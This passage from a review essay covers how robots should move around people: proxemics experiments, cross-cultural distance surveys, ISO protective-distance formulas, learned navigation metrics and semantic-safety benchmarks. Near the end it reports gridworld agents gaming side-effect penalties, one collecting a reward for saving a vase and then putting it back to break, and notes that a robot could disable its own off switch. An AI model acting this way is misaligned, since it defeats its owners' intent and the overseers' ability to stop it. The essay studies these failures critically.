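Without the norm maps, the networks learned little more from so few examples than to wait on unoccupied floor. This is good evidence for building sociology into the input when data are scarce. However, the results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. Racca and colleagues write that every trained model with norm maps reached the target for yielding, but only two of the eighteen averages they report are 0.4 or above. No model reached the target for priority. Low scores do not always mean bad positions, because the marked areas were small and a slight shift lowers the score a lot. In one case, an expert preferred a model's choice to the original annotation. A more worrying result is that one network's output for priority positions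 included yielding positions in 16 of 30 scenes that an expert inspected.

NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* summarises later tests on a real robot, in which people could often tell from its position and movement whether it would yield or go first. When it claimed priority, they expected a clearer signal and some justification. They also read meaning into accidental movements, so if the robot paused only for safety, someone might take its turn. Participants in an earlier experiment valued a fixed waiting spot because it made the robot visible and predictable, even though people adapt where they stand.

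A home robot should park somewhere easy to reach but out of the way. Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues at Amazon trained a model on floor maps on which users had marked parking spots for the robot.

### How people react when a robot comes close

Experiments in which people choose the distance give mixed results. When Walters and colleagues asked people to approach a robot, 60% stopped within Hall's personal or social zone, and the other 40% went closer. In a more interactive task by Hüttenrauch and colleagues, almost everyone stood in the personal zone. Takayama and Pantofaru found that people who knew robots well stayed closer to them, and that people stayed farther away when they and the robot looked at each other.

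*Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) reviews these studies and reports a different kind of experiment, on how people react when a robot or a person comes too close. The 85 participants, mostly Dutch, looked for five characters on a *Where's Waldo?* poster that contained only three of them, so nobody could finish early. After a minute, either a 140 cm robot or an actor of the participant's own sex approached at 0.4 or 1.0 m/s and tried to enter the participant's intimate zone. Observers then scored videos of the participants for negative emotional reactions, positive emotional reactions and physical avoidance, each from 1 to 5.

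The three scores added up to an average of 11.26 for people approached by an actor and 9.71 for people approached by the robot. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Approaching faster made no significant difference.

Joosse and colleagues suggest that people may forgive a robot as they forgive a small child or a tourist who does not know the rules. But participants also showed stronger *positive* reactions to the actors, such as pleasant expressions and leaning towards them, and they stepped away from robots and actors about equally. The result could just mean that people respond more to people. The actors may also have surprised participants more, because they wore trainers, while the robot's motors were audible in the quiet room. The robot was also shorter. And the actors had instructions to ignore the participant and avoid eye contact, which is stranger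 in a person who has just walked up to you than in a robot.

The sample was also too small. The researchers calculated that they needed 136 people, and they now call premature a different conclusion they drew from a preliminary analysis. The leniency is plausible, but a designer should not use it to justify a smaller distance. A participant who keeps searching the poster may be absorbed in the task and still dislike having a robot so close.

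In their second experiment, which followed up on the noise, a robot drove up to each of 80 participants while playing an engine-like sound that either rose and fell with its intended movement or stayed constant. People rated the robot with the varying sound as more likeable and more intelligent, and found the sound more helpful for anticipating what it would do (3.35 against 2.73 out of 5). They felt slightly safer with a 78 cm robot than with a 163 cm one. Gentle acceleration had no measurable effect. This sample was also too small, as the researchers said they needed at least 184 participants. Still, both this experiment and the lift tests suggest that people judge an approach partly by whether they can tell what the robot will do next, and they can't tell that from distance alone. Distance on its own is also a weak predictor of how people rate a robot.

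### Differences between countries

Hall thought culture determined how close people stand. He contrasted "contact" cultures in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab world, where people stand closer and touch more, with "non-contact" cultures in North America, northern Europe and Asia. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on a much larger scale in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*. In 2013 they showed 8,943 people in 42 countries a drawing of two figures at either end of a line representing 220 cm. Participants imagined themselves as one figure and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation if it were a stranger, an acquaintance or someone close to them.

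The average preferred distance from strangers ranged from under 90 cm in countries such as Argentina, Peru, Ukraine and Bulgaria to over 120 cm in Romania, Hungary and Saudi Arabia. Argentina and Peru fit Hall's division, but Saudi Arabia does not. People in warmer countries preferred to stand closer to strangers, by about 0.8 cm for each degree of average temperature, but further from people they were close to, by about 1.3 cm per degree.

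How a country ranks on preferred distance depends on who is approaching. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) reported that Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers but were among those who wanted the least from people they knew well. The Romanian sample had 56 people, only eight of them men, so it would be rash to give a robot a Romanian setting based on this result.

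Sorokowska and colleagues' survey gives overall averages of 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close people. These are probably not plain averages, because they match the intercepts of the survey's statistical models, which are the values the models predict when every other factor is zero. The survey also ends Hall's social zone at 2.1 m, although Hall extended it to 3.66 m, and respondents could not choose a distance above 2.2 m on the drawing. Most importantly, it measured the distances people preferred on paper, and the approaching figure was a human rather than a robot. Preferences also change with events. Surveys from before the COVID-19 pandemic and from mid-2021 show that preferred distances increased by about half worldwide.

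There is much less evidence about robots approaching people in different countries. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* mentions studies of cultural norms in social robotics, which concluded that more work was needed. In *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*, Xiao, Mead and Mirsky (2023) wrote that they knew of no model of social robot navigation that accounted for culture and had been tested in more than one culture.

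For their own study, Xiao and colleagues had local researchers walk towards oncoming pedestrians on a campus in the United States and another in Israel, then move left or right when they were about 1 m away. The two people gently bumped into each other in about three of 145 encounters in the United States and about 38 out of 100 in Israel. In the United States, 69% of encounters went smoothly when the researcher moved right and 54% when the researcher moved left, which suggests a convention of keeping right. The study found no significant difference between the sides in Israel.

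The large difference in bumping may be partly due to the place or the crowd, because the American encounters took place in a hallway and the Israeli ones on an enclosed pavement. The results for milder conflicts in Israel are also inconsistent. They imply about 49 trouble-free encounters when sorted by where the researcher was looking, but about 18 when sorted by the side the researcher took. These findings do not establish how closely a robot may approach Israelis or Americans.

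### What a robot can infer from a person's country

A difference between national averages is a poor guide to individuals unless people within each country have similar preferences. Suppose people want strangers to stop 90 cm away on average in one country and 120 cm away in another. Suppose also that individual preferences in both countries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 35 cm, so about two thirds of people fall within 35 cm of their national average. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the 90 cm country will want more distance than the other in about 27% of pairs.

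The survey by Sorokowska and colleagues also found variation within countries. Women wanted about 3.7 cm more distance from strangers than men did, contrary to most earlier studies, and a 40-year difference in age added about 3 cm to the preferred distance from acquaintances. Neither figure would help a robot much in choosing a distance from a particular person, and where that person lives may not help either. Hall's earlier paper, *A System for the Notation of Proxemic Behavior* (1963), describes an anthropologist who still barricaded himself behind his desk to keep French people at a distance after twelve years of working with them.

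A robot can reasonably use the average for the place where it works as a starting point, and then correct it from how the person reacts. If *m* is the local average and *d* is the distance to which the person steps back, a standard estimate of their preference is

m + w(d − m), with w = s² / (s² + e²)

where *s* is the spread of preferences in the population and *e* is the typical error in reading a preference from one step. With *s* = 35 cm and *e* = 20 cm, *w* is about 0.75. If someone steps back to 140 cm, the robot's estimate becomes about 128 cm in the first country and 135 cm in the second. One reaction has shrunk the difference between the countries from 30 cm to about 7 cm. Researchers would have to measure both spreads for robots, which is one use for recordings of people reacting to an approaching robot.

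This method requires the robot's location but not anyone's nationality. Guessing nationality from a face or an accent would often be wrong, and it would risk the kind of prejudice that Azeem and colleagues found in language models. Location is more useful for conventions such as which side to pass on, because the robot has to match what others around it will do. A visitor from a country where people keep left will usually be trying to learn the local rule too.

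## Speed, danger and urgency

The distance a robot should keep also depends on its speed, because it needs time to notice a person and then stop. Engineers have a standard formula for the distance needed to prevent collisions, but it doesn't cover whether people are comfortable with a robot at that distance.

### The protective distance

The most detailed rules are for industrial robots and come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025). Its standard, ISO 10218, has one part on the robot and another on the installation around it, and both current editions date from February 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, the second part now includes ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for robots that work beside people. Designers can let people guide the robot by hand, or limit its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. They can also use *speed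 and separation monitoring*, in which the robot tracks how far away people are and slows down or stops before it can hit them.

A robot that works this way must stay at least a protective distance *S* from every person while it moves. In the form familiar from ISO/TS 15066, with constant speeds before braking,

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

- *v_h* is the speed at which the person approaches. Designers assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, unless the system measures it.
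- *v_r* is the robot's speed towards the person.
- *T_r* is the time the system takes to react, and *T_s* the time the robot then takes to stop.
- *B* is the braking distance.
- *C* allows for an arm or leg that reaches past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.
- *Z* allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose a robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at a steady 2 m/s² and needs 0.3 m for *C* and *Z* together. Its braking distance is then v_r²/4, and its stopping time is v_r/2.

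| Robot's speed | Person walks | Robot travels before braking | Robot brakes | Allowances | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.04 m | 0.01 m | 0.30 m | 0.83 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.16 m | 0.16 m | 0.30 m | 1.58 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.60 m | 0.32 m | 0.64 m | 0.30 m | 2.86 m |

In every row, the largest item is the distance the person walks while the robot is reacting and braking. The same formula gives a speed limit for any distance. At 1.2 m, the edge of Hall's personal zone, this robot may travel at about 0.5 m/s, and within 0.62 m it may not move at all. It could never hand anyone a drink under this rule alone, so its designers would have to limit its force for the last half metre.

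ISO 10218 is a standard for workplaces. ISO says its second part does not cover conditions such as public access, and the standard also leaves out noise, although noise can be a significant hazard. Robots that look after people have their own standard, ISO 13482. Eide and Holt (2026), writing in *ARC* in September, still cited its 2014 edition, along with a draft standard for robots that must balance to stay upright. All these documents, they point out, concern physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, and none helps a robot decide whether it should be in the room.

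### A safe speed can still be unpleasant

A robot carrying laundry might move at 1.6 m/s straight towards someone reading on a sofa, start braking 3 m away and stop well short of their feet. It would have kept its protective distance throughout, but the person could already have pulled their feet up. The formula for that distance has no term for whether a person has seen the robot, knows that it will brake or is asleep.

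Driving slowly is not a general solution. At 0.2 m/s the robot would take 40 seconds to cover an 8 m hallway, while the rest of the family waited behind it. There is also little evidence about which speeds people dislike. Joosse and colleagues found no significant effect of speed in their poster experiment, but both speeds they tested were slower than a brisk walk.

Anthony Francis and thirty colleagues treat speed as one part of a larger problem. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, they define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goal while adjusting its behaviour so that those around it are no worse off, or are even better off. They break this down into eight principles:

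1. *Safety.* Do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings, including the wallpaper.
2. *Comfort.* Do not cause annoyance or stress, for example through excessive speed, jittery driving or sudden head movements.
3. *Legibility.* Move in a way that lets others work out where the robot is going.
4. *Politeness.* Do not cut people off, and say "excuse me" when there is too little room.
5. *Social competency.* Follow local norms, such as which side to pass on.
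6. *Understanding other agents.* Predict what people are about to do, and notice whether two of them are talking before driving between them.
7. *Proactivity.* Take the initiative when everyone is waiting for everyone else, for example by inviting a person to enter the lift first.
8. *Contextual appropriateness.* Behave as the present situation requires.

Francis and colleagues suggest treating the first seven as objectives, alongside the robot's task, and using the eighth to set the weight of each. The robot picks the action with the highest total Σ w_i(c) s_i, where *s_i* is how well the action does on objective *i* and *w_i*(*c*) is that objective's weight in context *c*.

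Their example of urgency is a hospital robot that is taking an emergency drug to a doctor when it meets visitors filling the corridor. Waiting for them scores 1.0 for politeness and 0.4 for the task, while squeezing through with an "excuse me" scores 0.3 for politeness and 1.0 for the task. If the robot were delivering clean sheets, and politeness and the task each had a weight of 1, waiting would win by 1.4 to 1.3. If the emergency raises the task's weight to 3, squeezing through wins by 3.3 to 2.2.

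The scheme is a useful way to organise the problem, but it does not specify the weights. Safety is one of the objectives in the sum, so if designers take the scheme literally, a large enough weight on the task would justify knocking over a visitor. Designers can avoid this by discarding every action that breaks the protective distance and applying the weights only to what remains. The drug robot could still move fast along an empty corridor, but it would have to slow down for the visitors.

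### Paths that people have rated

The weights could come from people's ratings instead of a designer's guess. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues took this approach in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. They built a dataset, SocNavData2026, and used it to train SN26, a *learned metric*, which is a model that scores robot behaviour in place of a hand-written formula.

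Each rating in the dataset consists of a path, a written context and a score from 0 to 1. Raters gave the score with a slider that ran from "extremely bad" through "fair" to "extremely good". The context is separate from the path, so the same movement can appear once as an office errand and once as an emergency. The file for a path records, at each moment:

- the robot's position, direction and speed, with its shape and type of drive
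- the task, which may be going somewhere, guiding someone, following someone or interacting with someone
- where each person is and which way they are facing
- the position and shape of objects, described in free text

It also includes the walls and a map. A separate file lists the raters' age, gender and country, so other researchers could check whether a metric suits one group better than another.

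The first version has 4,427 paths, 182 from real robots and 4,245 from simulators. Simulation is cheap and is the only ethical way to obtain examples of a robot driving dangerously. The researchers then removed some or all of the walls from many scenes, which brought the total to 7,472.

Raters watched videos of the paths from above. Forty-nine people produced 6,481 ratings, but the final dataset contains only 4,402 rated paths from 22 people. The researchers dropped 15 people who had not answered all 15 control questions. They checked the other 34 with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight people contradicted themselves too often on five questions that appeared twice, and six disagreed too much with the average answers of the most consistent raters. Presumably two people failed both checks, since the researchers removed only 12 at this stage.

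It makes sense to remove raters who contradict themselves, although five repeated questions are few to judge anyone by, as Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues acknowledge. Removing raters who disagree with the others is harder to defend when the subject is social acceptability. Someone who gives low scores to every fast robot may be clicking at random, or may walk with a stick and find fast robots dangerous. The filter cannot distinguish these cases, and the remaining raters will seem to agree more than the people a robot will meet.

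### How SN26 scores a path

SN26 turns a path and its context into one score in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads the context and answers ten questions about it with numbers from 0 to 100. They include how urgent and how risky the task is, how fast the robot should move, how far it should stay from people and how far bumping into someone would be justified.
2. For each moment of the path, a program adds the robot's movements and a set of conventional measurements, such as the distance to the nearest person, any collisions and the time until the robot would hit somebody.
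3. A *recurrent neural network* reads these lists of numbers in order. After each one it updates an internal memory, so a near miss at the beginning can still affect the result at the end.
4. A smaller network turns the final state of the memory into a score between 0 and 1.

Training on about 90% of the paths adjusted the network to reduce the average squared difference between its scores and the raters'. On 211 paths not used in training, its scores differed from the human scores by 0.16 on average, about a third of the way from "fair" to "extremely good". On the control questions, which many people had answered, its scores differed from the average answer by only 0.053. Much of the larger error therefore probably comes from variation among individual raters.

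The researchers also correlated different measures with the human scores. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Measure | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.797 |
| Largest number of people within 0.4 m | −0.415 |
| Collisions with objects | −0.387 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.366 |
| Highest value of a formula for fear | −0.341 |
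| Shortest time to a collision | 0.121 |
| Directness of the path | 0.105 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.009 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a measure accounts for, about 64% for SN26 and 17% for the best hand-written measure. The correlation in the last row looks odd, but it rises to 0.397 if paths are only ranked by distance and by score. This is probably because a 20 cm difference matters a great deal next to someone's elbow but not at all on the far side of the room.

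SN26 has an advantage here because it combines nearly all the other measures and learned from the same group of raters. A fairer comparison would be with a weighted sum of the hand-written measures, fitted to the same ratings, but the researchers do not report one. Still, the gap is large, and the table is good reason not to rank robots by any single measure from its lower rows.

### The same path in a fire

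Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues tested whether SN26 had learned anything about urgency by simulating a robot that has to get past people standing or walking between it and its goal. They varied how far the robot swerved and drove it at 0.2 to 1.6 m/s, using the same range of motions for each written context. In one context, a restaurant robot has detected a fire and is looking for an extinguisher. In another, a robot is carrying laboratory samples containing a deadly virus.

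An 8 m path takes 40 seconds at the lowest speed and 5 seconds at the highest. For the restaurant robot, SN26 scores the slow run close to zero, whatever route it takes. For the robot with the virus, SN26 penalises the fast run and passing close to someone more than it does in the fire. This is roughly what most people would want, because a person who sees flames will forgive a robot for rushing past, but nobody wants a robot carrying deadly samples to trip.

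The protective distance is the same in both cases because a fire does not change the robot's braking ability. With the brakes assumed earlier, a robot at 1.6 m/s needs 2.86 m between itself and a person who might walk towards it. A robot that relied on SN26 alone could therefore get a high score for a run that the safety formula rules out. The robot should use the formula to set its speed limit and the score to choose among the speeds below it.

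Another test gives reason to doubt how much SN26 has learned about context. The researchers removed one group of inputs at a time, retrained the network and measured the error. The average error rose from 0.160 to 0.191 without the measurements of how often the robot entered people's space. It rose only to 0.162 without the urgency of the task and the preferred speed, to 0.161 without the inputs on risk, and to 0.165 without those on importance, comfort and predictability.

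Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues blame inconsistent answers from the language model. Another explanation is that the groups overlap, so a network that loses "urgent" can partly reconstruct it from "important". Removing all the context at once would have tested this, but they do not report doing so. Raters may also have looked mainly at the moving shapes and paid little attention to the text. The fire example cannot show which explanation is right, because no one rated those simulated runs. One of the ten questions is how fast the robot should go, so some of the sensible behaviour in the example may come from Claude instead of the raters.

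The dataset is also narrow. It covers indoor areas measuring 6 to 10 m on each side, furnished with chairs, shelves, tables, lights and plants. The format allows for guiding and following people, but every task so far is to go to a place. The dataset includes no hospital corridors, no robots handing things over and no information about noise, so a metric trained on it cannot learn about these from the data.

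### Scoring moments or whole paths

Researchers also trained metrics on two earlier datasets, SocNav1 and SocNav2. SocNav1 contains scores for scenes with a robot, objects and people, including people interacting with each other, but the scenes are still and so cannot show speed. SocNav2 added short periods of movement and a goal for the robot, but not complete paths. Neither dataset includes the purpose of the task.

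Whether a metric scores whole paths or single moments matters for behaviour that is bad only over time. A robot that passes someone at a distance of 1 m has done nothing unusual. If it then follows the same person round the house at 1 m for ten minutes, each moment looks much like the harmless one, but the person will want to know why it is following them. A metric for whole paths can take this into account, but its single score does not show which moment was wrong. A metric for moments is better suited to helping an engineer find that moment and fix the robot.

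In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) asked whether hand-written measures were enough without a learned metric. They drove a real wheeled robot past people in eight situations, such as overtaking a pedestrian, turning a blind corner and dealing with a curious person who keeps getting in the way. Each situation was run with three different settings, for a total of 24 runs. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it anticipated collisions.

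The researchers then sorted the runs into two groups, once by the ratings and once by eleven standard measures, and compared the groupings. On their scale, 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Using all eleven measures gave a score of −0.04. The best combination of five scored 0.54: the robot's average speed, its average distance to the closest person, the time it spent in people's intimate zones, the time it spent in their personal zones, and a calculation of how much the robot and the people pushed each other off course.

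Trepella and colleagues found the combination that scored 0.54 by trying all 2,047 possible combinations on the same 24 runs. With so many attempts, some will fit well by luck, and only new runs could show whether this is one of them. The results for single measures are more believable because the table for SN26 also shows that closeness matters. Distance and time in the intimate zone tracked most of the ratings. Average speed tracked how well people thought the robot anticipated collisions but not how friendly they found it, and no measure captured smoothness well.

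The robot never exceeded 0.6 m/s, so the study cannot show how people judge a fast robot. Its raters, like those of SocNavData2026, also watched moving shapes from above, in safety. Trepella and colleagues concede that such animations lack the psychological effect of sharing a room with a robot. Animations are a reasonable way to test whether a route looks considerate, but they are poorly suited to testing whether a 30 kg robot frightens people when it comes round a corner.

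### Dangers that depend on meaning

A robot that drives slowly and keeps its distance can still endanger someone, for example by handing a toddler a cup of boiling coffee. The danger here comes from the object and who receives it, rather than from the robot's movement. Neither the protective distance nor SN26 accounts for these factors.

Google DeepMind tests this kind of understanding with the ASIMOV series of benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, whose questions come partly from hospital reports of real injuries. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines the score as the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgements of what is safe. Random answers scored 49%, and two leading models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about 90% on the injury questions. GPT-4 Turbo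 scored 92% when its instructions included Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% across the whole benchmark.

A yes-or-no question is an easy way to examine a robot's judgement. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made the successor, ASIMOV-2.0, more demanding. It has three parts:

- *Injury* has 319 written scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the robot is considering whether to tell her at once. The model has to name the likely injury and how severe it would be, then predict what the robot's action would change.
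- *Video* has 287 short generated clips, a third of which lead to a realistic injury. The model has to recognise the danger and identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented it.
- *Constraints* has 164 pictures, each with a limit on a particular robot, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kg. The model has to point to objects that the robot can safely handle.

One AI model wrote the benchmark's material from injury reports and industrial safety rules, and another could criticise it. Human raters supplied the answers. The researchers removed cases on which the raters disagreed, so the benchmark covers relatively clear dangers.

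In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They did worse as the questions came closer to what a robot has to do. The best models scored 74% on predicting how an action would change the risk, and 66% on judging how severe the remaining danger would be. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the last moment to intervene by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot moving at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time. In the tests of constraints, the models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

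This last weakness was partly due to training. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 examples in which it first listed every object in the picture, then checked each against the limit. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the major models they tested.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out on 30 July 2026. It tests models that plan and pass commands to a second model that moves the robot. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. Google's launch posts give no scores for it and refer readers to a technical report.

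There are figures for two related tests from the same launch. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe one as a test of keeping to physical limits and the other as a test of detecting people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article for a software company, gives the results as follows:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 m |
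|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google's own model improved this much in about four months. But 93% is far too low for a robot's only protection against hitting someone. Jindal and colleagues hope that AI systems will eventually satisfy ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. At a level common for industrial robots, the standard allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

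A threshold of 1 m is also too short at speeds above about 0.35 m/s, given the brakes and 0.2-second reaction time assumed earlier. According to Utomo, the streaming version of the model accepts one camera image per second, and a person can walk 1.6 m between images. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a document on the model's uses and limits, Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transport. A fast, simple distance sensor should stop the robot, while the large model should handle less urgent decisions, such as what to do about the coffee.

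Some dangers depend on who is allowed to do what. Eide and Holt, who work for a company that proposes certificates for robots, give the example of a care-home resident who says "Give me my insulin". They think the robot should politely decline and fetch a nurse, even if it could carry out the request. The violation rates they cite from ASIMOV come from pointing at objects in pictures, so they don't show that leading models fail at this, as Eide and Holt claim. A test of the insulin case would need a resident who asks, a robot that is able to comply and a rule about who may give medicines.

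Answering questions correctly also does not guarantee acting correctly. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) is a benchmark of household hazards that tests the two separately. In one test, models are given dangerous instructions to carry out in a simulated home. In the other, they only judge whether the same instructions are risky. The acting robot's instructions do not mention safety, so it has to notice the hazard itself, as it would in a real kitchen.

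Robots often behave unsafely even when they complete their tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites SafeVLA-Bench, in which Fan and colleagues checked recordings of simulated robots against written safety rules. Policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule. Other researchers let a leading AI model control a real robot arm directly, and had to stop the tests after unsafe movements damaged the hardware.

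## Wasted resources and shared belongings

A robot can use a sensor to measure its distance from a person, but no sensor measures waste, and a camera can't show whether a cup on a shelf is free to use or belongs to a colleague. The people affected may also be absent, in which case the robot doesn't see anyone step back or complain.

### One running tap, three judgements

Suppose a kitchen tap is running at 6 litres a minute. A robot might be using the water to rinse plates or fill a watering can, or it might have filled a glass and left the tap on.

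| Why the tap is running | Time | Water | A likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing up | 4 minutes | 24 litres | Fine to most people, wasteful to some |
| Watering a plant | 20 seconds | 2 litres | Fine |
| Forgotten | 40 minutes | 240 litres | Wasteful |

A five-second clip of the tap would show half a litre of water in all three cases. To label it, a rater would have to know what the water was for, and even that might not be enough. On a boat with a 100-litre tank, the washing-up uses a quarter of the supply. A neighbour may object if the robot takes the two litres for the plant from their outside tap. The rater would also have to know what happened after the clip, because a robot that closes the tap ten seconds later has done nothing wrong.

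Forgetting to turn off a tap is also hard to label, because appropriateness labels apply to actions and this is a failure to act. Raters need a recording long enough to show that the robot did not come back to turn it off, whereas a single picture is often enough to judge whether a robot is standing too close to someone.

### Penalties for side effects

Before researchers had language models that could reason about taps, they looked for a general rule that would make a robot careful without a list of everything it might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot its usual reward minus a penalty:

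reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the robot acts, and *s′* is a *baseline*, a state to compare it with. The function *d* measures how much worse *s* is than *s′*, and β sets how much that matters. Their measure, *relative reachability*, counts the options that the robot has closed off:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

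The sum covers all *N* possible states *x*. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the robot could still get from *s* to *x*, and 0 if it could not. Breaking a vase leads to a large penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. There is no penalty for moving a chair, since the robot can move it back.

Water is a harder case, for example in a house with a 10-litre tank and a dry plant that needs 2 litres. The tank can hold any whole number of litres from 0 to 10 and the plant can be dry or watered, which makes 22 states. At the start the robot can reach 20 of them, since it cannot water the plant and still have 9 or 10 litres. If it pours 2 litres down the drain, it loses access to 4 states, for a penalty of 4/22 ≈ 0.18. If it gives the 2 litres to the plant, and the plant stays wet, it loses all 11 states with a dry plant, for a penalty of 0.50, nearly three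 times the penalty for wasting the water. If the plant can dry out again, the penalty for watering drops to 2/22 ≈ 0.09, which is lower than the penalty for wasting the water. These penalties are the same whether or not anyone wanted the plant watered.

The task reward has to supply that information. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. The reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking into the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works if the owner asked for an omelette or a watered plant. It does not help with water the owner never mentioned, such as the water for rinsing a stack of plates, because the penalty is the same whether a litre cleans a plate or runs straight down the drain.

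The choice of baseline causes trouble of its own. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in *gridworlds*, small simulated maps made of squares:

- *The starting state.* In a simulated sushi restaurant, the robot took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer could not eat it, because eating sushi is irreversible.
- *Inaction*, meaning the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break.
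- *Stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and projects both into the future. With relative reachability, this avoided both problems.

None of them deals properly with the tap. If somebody else left it running, the water would also be lost if the robot did nothing, so under either inaction baseline the robot receives no penalty for walking past. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, using the example of a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the driving program did nothing, so the program receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

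The stepwise version also fails when the robot opened the tap itself. It penalises opening the tap as if the robot will do nothing afterwards and the water will keep running. At the next step, the tap is already running in the comparison world as well. The measure counts only losses, so closing the tap does not reduce the penalty, and a robot that closes it receives the same total penalty as one that leaves it on.

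*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a related method called *attainable utility preservation*. It replaces the states with a set of other goals the robot might have had and penalises any change in the robot's ability to achieve them. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to make the robot more cautious. The method penalises gains as well as losses, because otherwise a robot could disable its own off switch without penalty. But a robot could then also be penalised for turning off a tap that someone else left running, since a fuller tank would leave it able to do more.

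### Working out preferences from a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot enters it, so the state of the room is evidence about their preferences. If a vase is still intact in the middle of a busy room, people must have been walking around it.

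Their algorithm considers different things that a person, Alice, might value, and simulates how she would have behaved in each case. It then picks the values θ that make the room's present state *s*₀ most probable:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over every past that ends in s₀, of the probability of that past if Alice values θ

The same reasoning applies to taps. Suppose people who don't care about wasting water leave a tap running half the time, and people who do care leave it running 5% of the time. The probability that a robot finds three taps closed is 0.5³ ≈ 0.13 if the residents don't care and 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 if they do, so this observation is about seven times as likely if they care.

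In gridworld tests, a robot that learned this way avoided the vase although its instructions mentioned only a door. It also learned to pick apples from seeing a basket with two apples in it. In a test more relevant to waste, Alice had two batteries and put one into a toy train, so the robot saw a working train and one remaining battery. It concluded that she wanted the train to run and that she did not want batteries. Shah and colleagues explain that these two preferences are hard to tell apart from this evidence. A robot that found clean plates and a half-empty bottle of washing-up liquid could similarly infer that the household wanted to get rid of the liquid.

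The method also misses anything the residents had no occasion to do. When the robot knew where Alice had started and the vase was nowhere near her route, it learned nothing about vases and broke one. A mop in a cupboard is similarly ambiguous, since either everyone puts it back or nobody has used it.

Shah and colleagues assumed that the robot already knew how its world worked and which features mattered. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, relaxed this assumption by training models to simulate human actions backwards in time. Their algorithm reproduced a specific movement skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state. This makes the method more practical, but it still infers what somebody wanted, whereas a norm depends on what people expect of each other. A robot cannot tell from a mop's position whether everyone expects the mop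 to be put back or one resident is tidy.

### Other people's keys and cups

Leaving a tool in the wrong place matters mainly because someone else will need it. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds other people's expected rewards, multiplied by a *caring coefficient* α, to the robot's own. In one gridworld, two agents must each make a box in a workshop with only one key.

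| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
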